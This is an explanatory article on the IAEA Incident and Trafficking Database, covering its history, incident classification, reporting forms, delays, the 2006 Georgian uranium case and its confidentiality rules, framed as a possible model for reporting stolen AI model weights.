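# The IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database, and whether a similar confidential channel could work for stolen AI model weights

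## What the database is and why governments set it up

The Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is a collection of reports that governments send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-related body in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Each report concerns nuclear or other radioactive material that someone stole, lost, smuggled or offered for sale, or that turned up where it should not have been. The IAEA has run the database since 1995. Each member country names a point of contact, an official who files its reports and passes on those from other countries. Members do not have to file reports.

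The arrangement may also be useful outside the nuclear field. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Like those who guard uranium, those who guard weights want to hear about thefts from others but would rather not disclose their own. Governments have used the ITDB to share such reports in confidence for three decades, so it is a natural starting point for a design.

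### The materials, and what it means to control them

In the database, nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium. Its most common form is the reactor fuel pellet, a ceramic cylinder about the size of a fingertip that power stations stack inside long metal tubes. Uranium comes in several isotopes, versions of the element that differ slightly in weight. A rare isotope, uranium-235, sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs, and enrichment raises its share. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), the handbook for the officials who file reports, defines high enriched uranium as uranium with at least 20% uranium-235. This and plutonium are the materials of most concern for weapons. Pellets for ordinary power stations are far below that threshold and give off little radiation when fresh. Uranium is sensitive mainly because someone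 could build a bomb with enough of the right kind.

With other radioactive material, the worry is the radiation itself. Hospitals use such material to treat cancer, factories use it to measure the density of materials, and inspection firms use it to photograph the inside of welds. Photographing welds, called industrial radiography, requires a small sealed capsule of a material such as selenium-75, which travels to work sites by road. In June 2026 a British courier took one to the wrong place in Aberdeen, according to a notice on the IAEA's *Events* page. Its activity was 555 gigabecquerels, or 555 billion atomic decays per second. A person who opened the container without knowing what was in it could be seriously harmed, although no one could make a nuclear explosive from the capsule.

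Some incidents involve contaminated material, such as scrap metal. When a factory closes, an old gauge containing a radioactive source may be thrown out, sold on by a scrap dealer and melted into a batch of steel. *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (Nuclear News, 2026) notes that contaminated goods still turn up at metal recycling sites, a sign that some countries have trouble keeping hold of sources they no longer use. Other sources are stolen. In *Missing or Stolen?*, an IAEA article for general readers, Gredinger and Kancsar explain that devices containing radioactive sources can look valuable, either for resale or as scrap. Many such thieves presumably want the metal or the van and don't know what else they have taken.

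Regulatory control is the supervision meant to prevent such incidents. A national authority licenses whoever holds the material, the holder keeps an inventory, and inspectors check the inventory against the material on site. The IAEA estimates, according to Nuclear News, that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material take place each year. Material is out of regulatory control when it should be under this supervision but is not, for whatever reason. The term does not imply a crime. It covers lost capsules as well as stolen ones, and sources that no authority ever recorded.

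### The smuggling cases of the early 1990s

Governments set up the database in response to nuclear smuggling rather than mislaid capsules. The first documented smuggling cases came in the 1990s, and some involved uranium that was close to weapons grade. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reproduces a table from a May 2002 report by the GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, that lists twenty cases involving high enriched uranium or plutonium between 1992 and 2001. In the first, in May 1992, Russian police recovered 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% that came from Luch, a Russian research and production enterprise. In March 1994 Russian police seized another 3 kilograms at the same enrichment. That August German police found 0.4 kilograms of plutonium, and in December Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of uranium enriched to 87.7%.

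Thirteen of the twenty cases occurred by the end of June 1995. The table lists Russia as the source in twelve of them, and the seizures took place in Russia, Lithuania, Germany and the Czech Republic. It attributes all thirteen to police investigations and none to an inventory check at the place the material came from. Material from the Czech seizure of December 1994 and two tiny ones there in June 1995 was enriched to 87.7%, and a fraction of a gram that German police found in June 1994 was enriched to 87.8%. All four may have come from a single batch. A police force that knew only about its own seizure could not have noticed this, which is why a pooled record would appeal to investigators.

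Member States asked the IAEA for help with illicit trafficking, and in March 1995 the Director General, the agency's head, presented a report on measures against it to the Board of Governors, the group of member States that oversees the agency's work. The Board asked him to go ahead with his proposals, which included a reliable database of trafficking incidents to help governments and better inform the public. On 3 August 1995 the IAEA wrote to its members that it was ready to receive reports and issue periodic summaries, and invited them to express interest and name their points of contact.

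Some governments included older cases in the first reports, going back as far as 1992, which may be why accounts of the founding differ. The text that Atomic Archive reproduces dates the database to 1993, the year from which the IAEA counts incidents in its published totals, but the agency's own chronology dates the start of the programme to 1995.

The letter of August 1995 invited States to report incidents, though the Board could have sought to make reporting a duty. The principle behind that choice still holds. In the Director General's yearly report on nuclear security, the IAEA (2025) repeats that responsibility for nuclear security within a State "rests entirely with that State". The agency has little standing to demand that governments account for thefts in their countries, but it can offer them a service that makes membership worth having. Any State may join, whether or not it belongs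 to the IAEA, by sending a formal nomination through its diplomatic mission, foreign ministry or nuclear security authority. States that don't join may still file reports, and some have, but they cannot see what others file.

### Three purposes

The database's terms of reference, which set the programme's rules, list three purposes. The IAEA says these have not changed substantially since 1995.

The first is exchange among States. A government that reports an incident informs every other participant, and the recipients can pass the news to their own police, customs and intelligence services. For example, customs officers who seize an unlabelled metal capsule can compare its markings or photograph with those in earlier reports from other countries to find out who lost it. The points of contact also form a network of people who can telephone one another, which may matter as much as the data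 when material has crossed a border. The IAEA uses the benefits of exchange to encourage reporting, and in a news release on its yearly figures it told countries that reporting a loss improves the odds of getting the material back.

The second purpose is analysis. IAEA staff, called the secretariat in programme documents, look for common threats, trends and patterns across the reports. Governments can use the results when responding to a particular event or writing policy against trafficking, and the agency uses them to plan its own security work. A single country may see a handful of thefts in a decade, too few to learn much from, so patterns such as the vulnerability of material during transport appear only when reports from many countries are combined.

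The database's third purpose is to give the media reliable basic information about trafficking when appropriate. Nuclear smuggling makes for dramatic stories, and a body with confirmed facts can correct exaggerated ones. This purpose is in tension with the other two, because governments share details on the understanding that outsiders will not read them. The IAEA therefore publishes only a short yearly factsheet of aggregate statistics and some further figures in reports to its governing bodies.

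### How the programme grew

When the GAO reported in 2002, 69 countries were taking part, about half of the IAEA's membership. IAEA (2017) counted 134 at the end of 2016, and the number rose by two in each of the next two years to reach 138 (IAEA 2018; IAEA 2019). Somalia and Togo brought the total to 145 in 2023, according to the IAEA's *Incidents of nuclear and other radioactive material out of regulatory control* (2024), and Nuclear News gave the same number in March 2026. Most of the growth came in the programme's first two decades, and the total has now levelled off. Participation overstates activity, because a State counts as a participant even if it never files a report, and only 34 of the 145 reported an incident in 2025.

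The database came to cover more kinds of incidents as its membership grew. At first it covered only illicit trafficking. In November 2000 the points of contact met in Vienna and recommended adding other unauthorized activities, and the IAEA agreed. From then on governments could report shipments that crossed a border by mistake, contaminated scrap, and what the agency's chronology calls "other trivial events". The current scope includes thefts, losses, illegal disposal, the discovery of material nobody was looking after, and failed attempts at any of the crimes. It also includes scams, such as selling a harmless substance as uranium.

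There were good reasons for the change. A lost source is available to anyone who picks it up, and a government seldom knows on the first day whether a missing capsule was stolen or is just a clerical error. But the change made smuggling cases a small minority of the entries. Gredinger and Kancsar put the confirmed cases of trafficking or malicious use at about 8% of the total. It also became harder to tell which reports dealt with trafficking, because the participants did not agree on a definition of the word until July 2015, twenty years after the database opened.

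The database programme began in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency drew up a plan against nuclear terrorism, and in March 2002 the Director General made the database an integral part of it. In 2003 the IAEA moved the programme to a new Office of Nuclear Security in the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security. The new office helped governments keep material away from thieves and terrorists, which is a more comfortable relationship than inspection for a government that has just lost something. The Department of Safeguards still receives incident reports, except for any sensitive parts that the reporting State has restricted.

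In 2012 the IAEA renamed the Illicit Trafficking Database the Incident and Trafficking Database, keeping the abbreviation ITDB. A subtitle, "Incidents of nuclear and other radioactive material out of regulatory control", described the contents better than either name.

Until 2011, the secretariat faxed out incident reports, printed its analyses on paper and distributed yearly aggregates on CD-ROM. That year a password-protected web portal became the main channel. An online reporting form followed in 2014, and the last fax reports arrived in 2017. The ITDB ran for sixteen years on little more than a standard form, a list of names and a fax machine, which is some encouragement for anyone considering a similar channel.

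### Three other systems that people confuse with it

Governments report nuclear matters to the IAEA through several channels, and the ITDB is separate from the others. Reporting to the ITDB does not release a State from its other obligations.

Safeguards reports are compulsory. A State with a safeguards agreement must account to the IAEA for its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the accounts to check that the government is honest about its uranium and plutonium. Safeguards do not cover a stolen selenium radiography capsule, because selenium is not nuclear material. If thieves took enriched uranium from a laboratory, the State would have to deal with the gap in its safeguards accounts whether or not it reported the theft to the ITDB.

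The Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE) is a secure website, open around the clock, where officials in IAEA member States share urgent information during a nuclear or radiological emergency, whether the cause is an accident, negligence or a deliberate act. They would use it to report a damaged reactor, for example, or a stolen radioactive source that may soon injure someone.

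The IAEA states in its guidelines that it did not design the ITDB to raise alerts or serve as an emergency response tool. The terms of reference encourage governments to report within 24 hours if they can, but the agency acknowledges that they rarely do, and a report may have to wait for laboratory results or a prosecutor's permission. A point of contact who learns of a dangerous theft therefore has to send a warning through the emergency channels and separately file a report to the database once the facts are reasonably firm. In some countries the same official handles both.

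The public news site for nuclear events, where the Aberdeen notice appeared, is the easiest of the three to mistake for the ITDB, because the IAEA hosts it and it covers some of the same kinds of incidents. National authorities write the notices and remain responsible for them, and anyone can read them. Many entries have nothing to do with missing material, such as a worker in Germany who received too high a dose or faulty steam valves at a Spanish power station. Others clearly overlap with the ITDB, such as the theft of medical isotopes during transport in Mexico. Publication can be slow, and the British regulator's notice about the June misdelivery is dated 2 September. Governments can also report misdelivered packages to the ITDB. The other participating States can look up whether Britain did so in this case, but the public cannot.

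## Deciding what to report, and filing it

Each government that joins the ITDB chooses which of its officials will file reports. Britain gave the job to the Home Office, its interior ministry, rather than to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR said in a reply to a freedom of information request, *IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database* (2026), that it does not report British incidents to the database and had found no evidence in its files that it ever had. So the body that first hears of a missing radioactive source may not be the one that reports it to the IAEA.

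The point of contact collects information about incidents within the State and reports it to the IAEA. Under the IAEA guidelines, this official needs only some knowledge of radiation instruments and units, and enough English to write a clear report. Formal authority matters more. The official needs the legal standing to collect information from police and regulators and to speak for the State, as well as a security clearance, because the State may classify the details. The IAEA encourages governments to name an alternate, who can come from a different agency. It also suggests keeping a national register that includes incidents the government has not yet reported, so that a successor can see which ones are still pending.

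### The fourteen types

An event belongs in the database if it fits one of 14 types, each of which falls into one or more of three groups. Group I covers incidents with a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, Group II covers those whose intent is undetermined, and Group III covers those where a link is absent or unlikely. The last column of the table shows who usually notices each type of incident, according to the IAEA's model, which is only a guide because countries divide the work differently.

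| Type | What it covers | Group | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Use of material to harm people, the economy or the environment | I | Police and security services |
| Unauthorized trade | Sale or other transfer between parties who know or believe that the material is radioactive | I | Police, customs |
| Unauthorized movement | Intentional transport that appears to serve a sale or malicious use | I | Police, customs |
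| Scam or fraud | Offer of harmless or fictitious material as nuclear or radioactive | I | Police |
| Missing | Disappearance with no evidence of theft, loss or misrouting | II | Regulator, licence holder |
| Theft | Stealing of material | I, II or III | Regulator, police, licence holder |
| Unauthorized possession | Holding of material without permission | I, II or III | Regulator, police, customs |
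| Loss | Physical loss, after the authorities have ruled out deliberate removal | III | Regulator, licence holder |
| Misrouting | Delivery to a wrong address, even briefly | III | Regulator, customs, licence holder |
| Discovery | Uncontrolled material that turns up outside a licensed site | III | Any of these, or a scrapyard |
| Unauthorized disposal | Throwing material away without permission | III | Regulator, scrapyard |
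| Unauthorized shipment | Shipment without the proper authorization and with no link to trade or malicious use | III | Regulator, customs, scrapyard |
| Unauthorized or undeclared storage | Material at a licensed site that the operator has not accounted for, or more than the licence allows | III | Regulator, licence holder, scrapyard |
| Other | Anything that fits no other type | III | Regulator |

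Theft, loss and missing all describe material that has gone from where it should be, and the choice between them depends on what the authorities know about the cause. If a hospital's inventory is one capsule short and nobody can say when or how it went, the capsule is missing. It becomes a theft if evidence appears that someone took it, and a loss only once the authorities have excluded that. "Loss" is therefore narrower here than in ordinary speech. A company will often be fairly sure that its material went by accident, and "loss" is the less embarrassing entry, but the company's confidence is not enough to rule out theft.

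When material turns up unexpectedly, its location determines how the incident is classified. A source found in a scrapyard is a discovery, but one found in a licensed laboratory's store and missing from the inventory is undeclared storage. A single capsule can also produce two incidents, a loss in one country and a discovery in another. This is one reason points of contact telephone each other before filing, since the same event may otherwise enter the database twice.

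Cases in which people hold or move material without permission are harder to classify, because the types depend on what those people knew and wanted. Unauthorized possession requires only that someone has the material. Unauthorized trade requires an actual or attempted transfer in which both sides know, believe or require that the goods are radioactive. A scrap dealer who unwittingly buys a gauge with a source inside is therefore not taking part in unauthorized trade. Transport is classified in a similar way. A container of contaminated steel goods that crosses a border without the right papers is an unauthorized shipment, which belongs in Group III. If a man drives a radioactive capsule across the same border to meet a buyer, that is an unauthorized movement, which belongs in Group I.

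The IAEA puts scams in Group I, with the most serious incidents, even though they involve nothing radioactive. In a scam, someone offers a harmless powder as uranium, or offers material that does not exist. The IAEA's reason is that the intent to commit fraud may indicate an intent to acquire the real material. This seems a little strained, since many fraudsters presumably want money and would not know where to find uranium. A better reason may be that a buyer who pays for fake uranium was looking for real uranium, and police elsewhere would like to know about him. The grouping is also practical, because a point of contact often cannot tell on the day of an arrest whether the powder is real. If the laboratory finds that it is harmless, the type changes from attempted trade to scam, but the group stays the same. For analysis, the IAEA counts the fake material with contaminated scrap and similar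 items, so a search for uranium cases does not bring up the scams.

### Three groups, and the word that took twenty years

The test for each group is one of likelihood, so a point of contact can choose Group I or Group III without conclusive proof, such as a conviction or a confession. The choice depends on the evidence the reporting State puts in its form. IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, the agency's public description of the system, defines all three groups by whether the form contains sufficient information to decide. A government that suspects a smuggling ring but leaves this out of its form has therefore reported a Group II incident.

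A theft can fall in any of the three groups, depending on what is known about the thieves' intent. If thieves take a source from a warehouse and police find messages in which they offer it for sale, the theft belongs in Group I. If police catch the thieves and establish that they wanted the copper cable beside the source, it belongs in Group III. If police never catch anyone, it belongs in Group II. Of the 20 thefts that governments reported in 2024, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) lists 11 in Group II and 7 in Group III, which leaves 2 for Group I. Unauthorized possession can also fall in any group, for the same reason.

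The current groups date from 2015. The IAEA first sorted incidents into three groups in 2006, but those groups did not clearly show which incidents were connected with trafficking. To fix this, the members needed to agree on a definition of trafficking, and the IAEA says only that a suitable one proved difficult to develop.

The popular term "nuclear smuggling" was too narrow. The IAEA's *Combatting Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*, a manual on detecting and responding to trafficking, avoids it because the problem extends to radioactive material that has no use in nuclear weapons. A broad term, however, could cover almost any unlicensed shipment. Criminal law also differs between countries, and probably few governments would want an IAEA definition to affect their prosecutions.

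The points of contact met in Vienna from 28 to 31 July 2015 and defined trafficking as moving or trading such material intentionally and without authorization, especially with a criminal purpose, whether proven or only possible. The act must be intentional, but it need not have a criminal purpose, and the material need not cross a border. They also agreed that the definition was for communication within the ITDB only. That restriction may well have made agreement possible, because no government had to change its laws or accept that a court could cite the text. They also approved the groups and the list of types, together called the Conceptual Framework, which the IAEA put into use in 2016.

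### How the news reaches the point of contact

Points of contact rely on inspectors, police, customs officers, companies and scrapyards to detect incidents. Licence holders notice theft and loss through inventory checks and alarms. Regulators hear from licence holders and find other cases during inspections. Police learn of cases through informants and investigations, and customs officers find them through border checks.

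States report to the IAEA database voluntarily, but a company may be required to report to its national authorities. In Britain, according to ONR's *Missing radioactive capsule in Western Australia and implications for the UK* (2023), an operator that loses radioactive material or has it stolen must put its emergency plan into action and notify the regulator. The voluntary international system therefore depends on compulsory national ones, and a country without a working duty to report will have little to pass on. The alternate point of contact for the Netherlands, a member since 1995, told Gredinger and Kancsar that the country reports regularly because it has solid detection equipment and clear lines for reporting after a detection.

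Scrapyards differ because most have no licence and some don't recognise a radioactive source when they see one. *Lost sources*, a page by the Australian radiation protection regulator ARPANSA, explains that sources often resemble ordinary steel or sit inside a steel casing, so people have thrown them out with other rubbish. A radiation detector at a yard's gate will pick up such a source, but the owner still has to know whom to call. The IAEA suggests that points of contact translate the incident form into the local language and distribute it.

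Police, by contrast, know what they have found. Every type of incident that always belongs in Group I comes to light mainly through police, security services or customs. These bodies may be reluctant to share information, and the IAEA warns that law enforcement agencies may report a case under investigation only to the judicial authorities, so that the point of contact never hears of it. The most serious incidents are therefore the most likely to stay with prosecutors. The IAEA's solution is to agree procedures beforehand that set the minimum police will release at once and what can follow later.

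### Filling in the form

The incident notification form has two parts. Part 1 holds the basic facts, and the minimum is short:

- the date of the incident
- its location
- its group
- its type
- the material involved, if known
- whether the authorities have recovered or seized the material, or otherwise brought it back under control

Part 2 is a written summary of what happened. It may describe the type of perpetrator (such as a thief or a terrorist), the motive and the status of the police investigation. It should not include names or other personal information about the people involved. A State can also restrict who sees Part 2.

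Before filing, the point of contact has to verify the facts, reconcile accounts from different agencies and agree with each of them on what information may leave the country. Most reports then go in through an online form, though states whose rules forbid sending such information electronically can still use paper. Since 2017 each field in the online form has matched a field in the database, so IAEA staff no longer retype entries. This removes one source of error, but if a government misunderstands the types or groups, its mistake now goes straight into the record unless someone queries it. Each incident's serial number begins with the year and month in which the database recorded it, which can be years after the incident happened, so anyone studying trends has to use the date of the incident instead.

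The volume of minor incidents became a burden for some countries. A busy port may find slightly contaminated goods every week, and completing a full form for each would take time that the official needs for serious cases. At the request of the points of contact, the IAEA created a simplified batch form, which States normally submit once a quarter. States can use it only for Group III incidents (excluding thefts) that involve contaminated material or a radioactive source below 100 megabecquerels (100 million atomic decays per second). The selenium capsule that went astray in Aberdeen was 5,550 times the limit. Nuclear material in any amount always needs a full form.

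The batch form's limits are sensible because they do not depend on radioactivity alone. Even a very weak source needs its own report if someone stole it, because a theft shows that a lock, a guard or a procedure failed, and other States can learn from the failure.

A report usually needs updating after it is filed. Police may recover the material, a laboratory may identify it, or details that the prosecutor had withheld may come out at trial. The point of contact then opens the original report, edits it and submits it again. An incident first reported as missing material can be reclassified as a theft or a loss once the facts are clear. A Group II theft can move to Group I or Group III, but only if the reporting State establishes what the thief intended. The online system stores each report under the State's profile, not the individual's, so a new point of contact can find and correct what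 a predecessor filed.

### Why reports come late

States rarely meet the 24-hour target because the facts usually take longer than a day to establish, and the IAEA guidelines allow for this. Under the guidelines, a report is timely if it arrives in the shortest time a point of contact needs to gather accurate and comprehensive information and complete the form, so a report can miss the 24-hour target by months and still count as timely.

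Identification causes some of the delay. Customs officers who seize a metal cylinder may know that it is radioactive, but they may need a specialist laboratory to identify what is in it. Prosecution adds to the delay, since a prosecutor may withhold even the exact type of material until the trial. Clearance also takes time, because a point of contact in a regulator's office may need permission from the police, the intelligence service and a ministry, none of which has any particular reason to hurry.

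Late reporting distorts the IAEA's yearly counts. Of the 252 government reports that the IAEA confirmed in its preliminary figures for 2006, 103 concerned events from earlier years. According to NucNet, a nuclear industry news agency, the IAEA said late reporting was the reason the count rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025.

*8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (Pashby, 2026) describes a list the Home Office released of the incidents it had reported. The list includes the killing of Alexander Litvinenko, who was poisoned with polonium-210 in London in 2006, but puts it under 2016. The journalist Tom Pashby suggests this may be because a public inquiry into the death published its findings that year. The 2016 entry could be a first report or an update to an older one.

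Late reports are still useful for studying trends, but they do little to help customs officers stop the material at the next border. The IAEA therefore asks for speed where an incident may affect other countries, for example when police arrest people of several nationalities or cannot tell where the material came from. The two-part form makes this easier because a government can send the few facts in Part 1 at once and add the narrative when the laboratory and the prosecutor have finished. Whether it does so depends mostly on whether the police agreed in advance to release those facts.

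### What voluntary means in practice

Members have no duty to report. The IAEA calls reporting the prerogative of the State, which decides case by case. The State also chooses how much to put in the summary. The secretariat may ask questions about a particular incident, and the point of contact's job includes answering them, but the guidelines provide for no inspections or penalties.

States still face some pressure to report. Non-binding IAEA guidance recommends that a State that loses control of material tell any other States the loss might affect, either directly or through a shared system, and reporting to the ITDB is one way to do so.

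Access depends on membership, not reporting, so a member that has never filed can read the others' reports and a non-member cannot, even if it reports every theft. A rule making access conditional on reporting would be hard to apply, because a country with few radioactive sources and good security may have nothing to report, and the IAEA could not tell its silence from concealment. Such a rule would also tempt governments to file trivial incidents to keep their access. The IAEA's terms let members that don't report benefit from the others' reports, but they also give every member an official who knows how to file when something serious happens.

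### A stolen radiography source

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a weld-inspection crew parks its van outside a hotel on Sunday night. Inside is a shielded container with an iridium-192 source of 2 terabecquerels, or 2 trillion decays per second. On Monday morning the van is gone and there is broken glass on the ground. ARPANSA lists stolen vehicles among the actual causes of missing sources, and notes that the thieves did not know what they were taking.

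The company calls the police and the regulator, and the regulator calls the point of contact that afternoon. The source could injure anyone who opens the container, so a warning also goes out through the emergency channels.

The broken glass makes this a theft. If the van had still been there with its locks intact, and nobody could remember loading the container, the source would have been reported as missing. The incident belongs in Group II because on Monday nobody has any evidence of motive, though a point of contact might be tempted to choose Group III because the thief probably wanted the van.

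The incident cannot go on the batch form because it is a theft, it is outside Group III, and the source is 20,000 times over the limit. The point of contact drafts a full report with Sunday's date, the town, the type and group, the isotope, and a note that the police have not recovered the source. The two-sentence summary in Part 2 leaves out the hotel's camera footage because the police do not want the thief to learn of it. The police approve the text on Thursday, and the point of contact files the report that day. This is three days late by the 24-hour standard, though quite prompt compared with usual practice.

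Three weeks later police find the van in a rented garage with the container unopened. The point of contact edits the report to show the recovery. The group stays the same, since finding the van doesn't establish why it was stolen. After five months two men plead guilty, and the police are satisfied that they planned to sell the van and its tools. The government adds this to the report, and the theft moves to Group III.

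If the police had found messages on the men's phones offering the source to a buyer, the theft would have moved to Group I. If they had caught nobody, it would have stayed in Group II, as most thefts do. Intent was undetermined in 86.6% of thefts, according to the IAEA's 2026 factsheet, which Pashby quotes.

### Georgia, 2006

A real case from Georgia took much longer to reach the database. *Uranium Smuggling Case* (Sokova, Potter and Chuen, 2007) recounts from press reports that the Georgian secret services learned that a Russian man from Vladikavkaz, across the border in North Ossetia, was looking for a buyer for 2 to 3 kilograms of enriched uranium. An undercover agent, who claimed to represent a man from a "serious organization", persuaded him to bring a sample to Tbilisi, where the authorities arrested him and three Georgian accomplices on 1 February 2006. The CIA had helped with the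 operation, according to RFE/RL's *Georgia* (2007).

A few short press items that month mentioned a seizure of about 80 grams of enriched uranium, and the Russian defence minister dismissed them. Nothing more became public for almost a year, until *The New York Times* published the story on 24 January 2007 and other outlets picked it up. By then a Georgian court had sentenced the seller to eight and a half years in prison, as Civil Georgia's *Georgia Says It Foiled Enriched Uranium Smuggling* noted.

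The IAEA had still received no report on 25 January, when its spokeswoman said that the agency was aware of the case and "expects formal notification from Georgian authorities soon" (Dawn, *IAEA warns of illicit material*). The IAEA's *Georgian Authorities Report Seized Illicit Nuclear Material* cited the Associated Press for the basic facts, and the agency later added a note that Georgia had notified it. UN News (2007) dates Georgia's report to the database to January 2007. Georgia must therefore have filed in the last week of that month, just under twelve months after the arrests and at least a day after newspapers reported the case.

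The official record, once it existed, was more accurate than the press coverage. Newspapers wrote of 100 grams, and Dawn's report dated the attempted sale to January 2005. Georgia reported 79.5 grams of uranium enriched to 89% and dated the incident to February 2006. Correcting such errors is one of the database's purposes, but a journalist who called the IAEA in the first days would have learned nothing beyond what the news agencies already had.

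All the usual causes of delay were present, but we can only guess which of them held up the report. Georgia needed help to identify the uranium and sent samples to the United States and Russia. An American laboratory measured the enrichment at 89.451%, while a Russian institute dismissed its sample as "insignificant" in size, Arms Control Today reported, although full analysis takes only a few grams. Georgia also had a trial and an undercover agent to protect. Its relations with Russia were very bad, and each country accused the other of withholding information. Russians took the timing of the publicity as proof that Georgia's leaders were using the case for political ends.

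Under the present rules, the case would probably be an attempted unauthorized trade in Group I, since the police stopped a sale in progress. Filing only Part 1 in February 2006 would have disclosed the date, the city, the type of incident and the fact that the authorities had seized the uranium. This would have exposed no agent, and some of the information was already in the newspapers. But the seller had reportedly left about 2 kilograms hidden in Vladikavkaz, and Georgian investigators might have feared that any official notice would prompt his associates to move it. The hidden uranium was also the strongest reason to tell the neighbouring countries quickly.

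The hidden uranium also shows why the summary in Part 2 matters. In Part 1, the material involved in the incident was the 79.5 grams that the authorities held. The seller's talk of kilograms could appear only in the summary, where another State might have found it the most useful detail. Such claims are common enough to need careful wording. When police in Moldova arrested six people in June 2011, the suspects claimed to have 9 kilograms of high enriched uranium, according to staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

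Georgia had another, larger case. A 1997 inventory found that about 2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% were missing from a physics institute at Sukhumi, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia. Sokova and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2007, the Georgian authorities had never reported it to the IAEA.

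## Who may see a report

When a government files a report, the secretariat notifies the points of contact in all the other participating States, who can read it on a password-protected portal. The ITDB has 145 participants, so news of a theft may reach 144 foreign governments. INTERPOL, the international police organization, can read part of the report. A scrapyard owner may hear about the theft from a regulator, and the public will see it only as part of a total published the following year.

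The table sets out the rules in the IAEA guidelines. Part 1 of the form holds the basic facts and Part 2 the narrative.

| Reader | Part 1 | Part 2 | Quarterly bulletins | Biennial analysis | Search dashboard | Yearly factsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting State | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other participating States | Yes | Yes, unless the reporting State restricts it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
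| IAEA Department of Safeguards and Incident and Emergency Centre | Yes | Yes, unless the reporting State restricts it | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| International organizations such as INTERPOL | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| National police, customs and licence holders | If the point of contact shares it | If the point of contact shares it | If the point of contact shares them | If the point of contact shares it | Only for the few officials with a login | Yes |
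| The public, and States that have not joined | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The secretariat posts each new form on the portal and removes it once a quarterly bulletin has covered it, though users can still ask for a copy. Every two years it also writes a longer analysis that draws on Part 2. The points of contact comment on the draft first, so a government can object to how it describes an incident. A State hosting a major public event can receive its own analysis, which no other State sees.

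Dashboard users can combine 13 search fields, including country, date, type of incident, isotope and whether the authorities recovered the material. A regulator could look up every theft since 2015 of an iridium-192 source that is still missing, and export the results to a spreadsheet. The dashboard contains nothing from Part 2, so anyone who wants to know how the thefts happened has to read the forms.

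International organizations have to apply for access, and the secretariat decides whether their work justifies it. Nuclear Engineering International lists INTERPOL, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organisation among those that have it. They never get Part 2, the narrative that investigators would presumably want most, and they don't get the biennial analysis because it uses Part 2. One likely reason for withholding Part 2 is that INTERPOL has many more members than the ITDB, so a government outside the programme could end up reading it. National police can still get the full report from their own point of contact.

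### Restricting Part 2

The first version of the form had no separate parts. In 1996 the IAEA divided it in two so that a State could limit who read the second part. Governments had probably objected to sending everything to everyone. A 2006 revision made the restriction clearer.

A State that restricts Part 2 still sends it to the secretariat. Other States and the other IAEA departments receive only Part 1 until the reporting State lifts the restriction, and the guidelines set no deadline for lifting it. Until then, the secretariat leaves the restricted details out of its analysis.

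Suppose the government had restricted Part 2 of its report on the stolen radiography van described in the previous section. Other States would still have learned from Part 1 that someone stole an iridium source from a particular town on a particular Sunday, and that the police had not recovered it. That is enough for a border post to start looking. But they would not have learned that the crew left the source in a van outside a hotel overnight. If several governments restricted reports of similar thefts, the biennial analysis could not show that parked vans were the common weakness. Regulators could act on that information for years after the search for any one source had ended.

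The restriction also applies equally to all readers, so a government cannot use it to show the summary to an ally and hide it from a rival. Georgia might have wanted to do this in 2006, when it needed American help with the seized uranium and was on very bad terms with Russia. The IAEA factsheet for 2013 lists both Georgia and Russia as participants. Under today's rules, a Georgian official in that position could restrict Part 2 and telephone the Americans. The guidelines allow such direct contact between States, and the secretariat keeps a list of points of contact for it.

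Part 1 has no equivalent protection, so a government that considers even the date and location too sensitive has to delay the report or not file one.

### What "confidential" means in the ITDB

Every participating government can see which State filed a report, although accounts of the database often describe it as confidential. The reporting country is one of the dashboard's search fields, and international organizations can search by it too. A State that reports a theft is therefore admitting to other governments that the theft happened.

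Other governments are supposed to keep the report confidential. The terms of reference reserve shared data for official use, and points of contact have to tell anyone they pass the data to about this restriction. Only officials who need the data for their work in nuclear security should receive it. A State should not publish another State's data without that State's prior consent.

The IAEA's labels add to the confusion, because an ordinary ITDB report is "restricted" but not "confidential". By default, the agency classes everything in the ITDB area of the portal as "Restricted Information", whether or not a State has limited access to Part 2. It defines this as information whose unauthorized disclosure "could be prejudicial to the interests of the Agency", for instance by causing embarrassment. The definition concerns harm to the IAEA, although a leak would usually do more harm to the State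 that lost the material. Documents marked confidential come in through other secure channels, and the agency stores them outside the portal, separately from the incident record.

Each State can give portal access to at most five people, including the point of contact and the alternate. This limit keeps the number of accounts manageable, but across 145 States it still allows up to 725 users, in addition to those at the secretariat and the international organizations. Users log in with a password and a one-time code from an email or an authenticator app. The agency maintains firewalls and scans for vulnerabilities, but it relies on users to protect their passwords and whatever they download. With so many possible readers, a prudent point of contact would write Part 2 on the assumption that an unfriendly intelligence service will read it.

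Reports leave out personal information about suspects, even when a State restricts Part 2. Customs officers therefore cannot use the ITDB to check a traveller's name, and police who want to identify a smuggler have to ask the State that made the arrest. Investigators preparing a prosecution can use the database mainly to find out which State to contact. Scott Purvis, then the head of information management in the IAEA's nuclear security division, told Power Technology that a participating State can look up an incident online or contact the affected State directly, and that the shared information helps countries recover material and prosecute suspects.

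### Inspectors among the readers

The Department of Safeguards receives reports on the same terms as participating States. This makes no difference for a stolen hospital source, but if a report involves uranium or plutonium, inspectors can compare it with the State's safeguards accounts.

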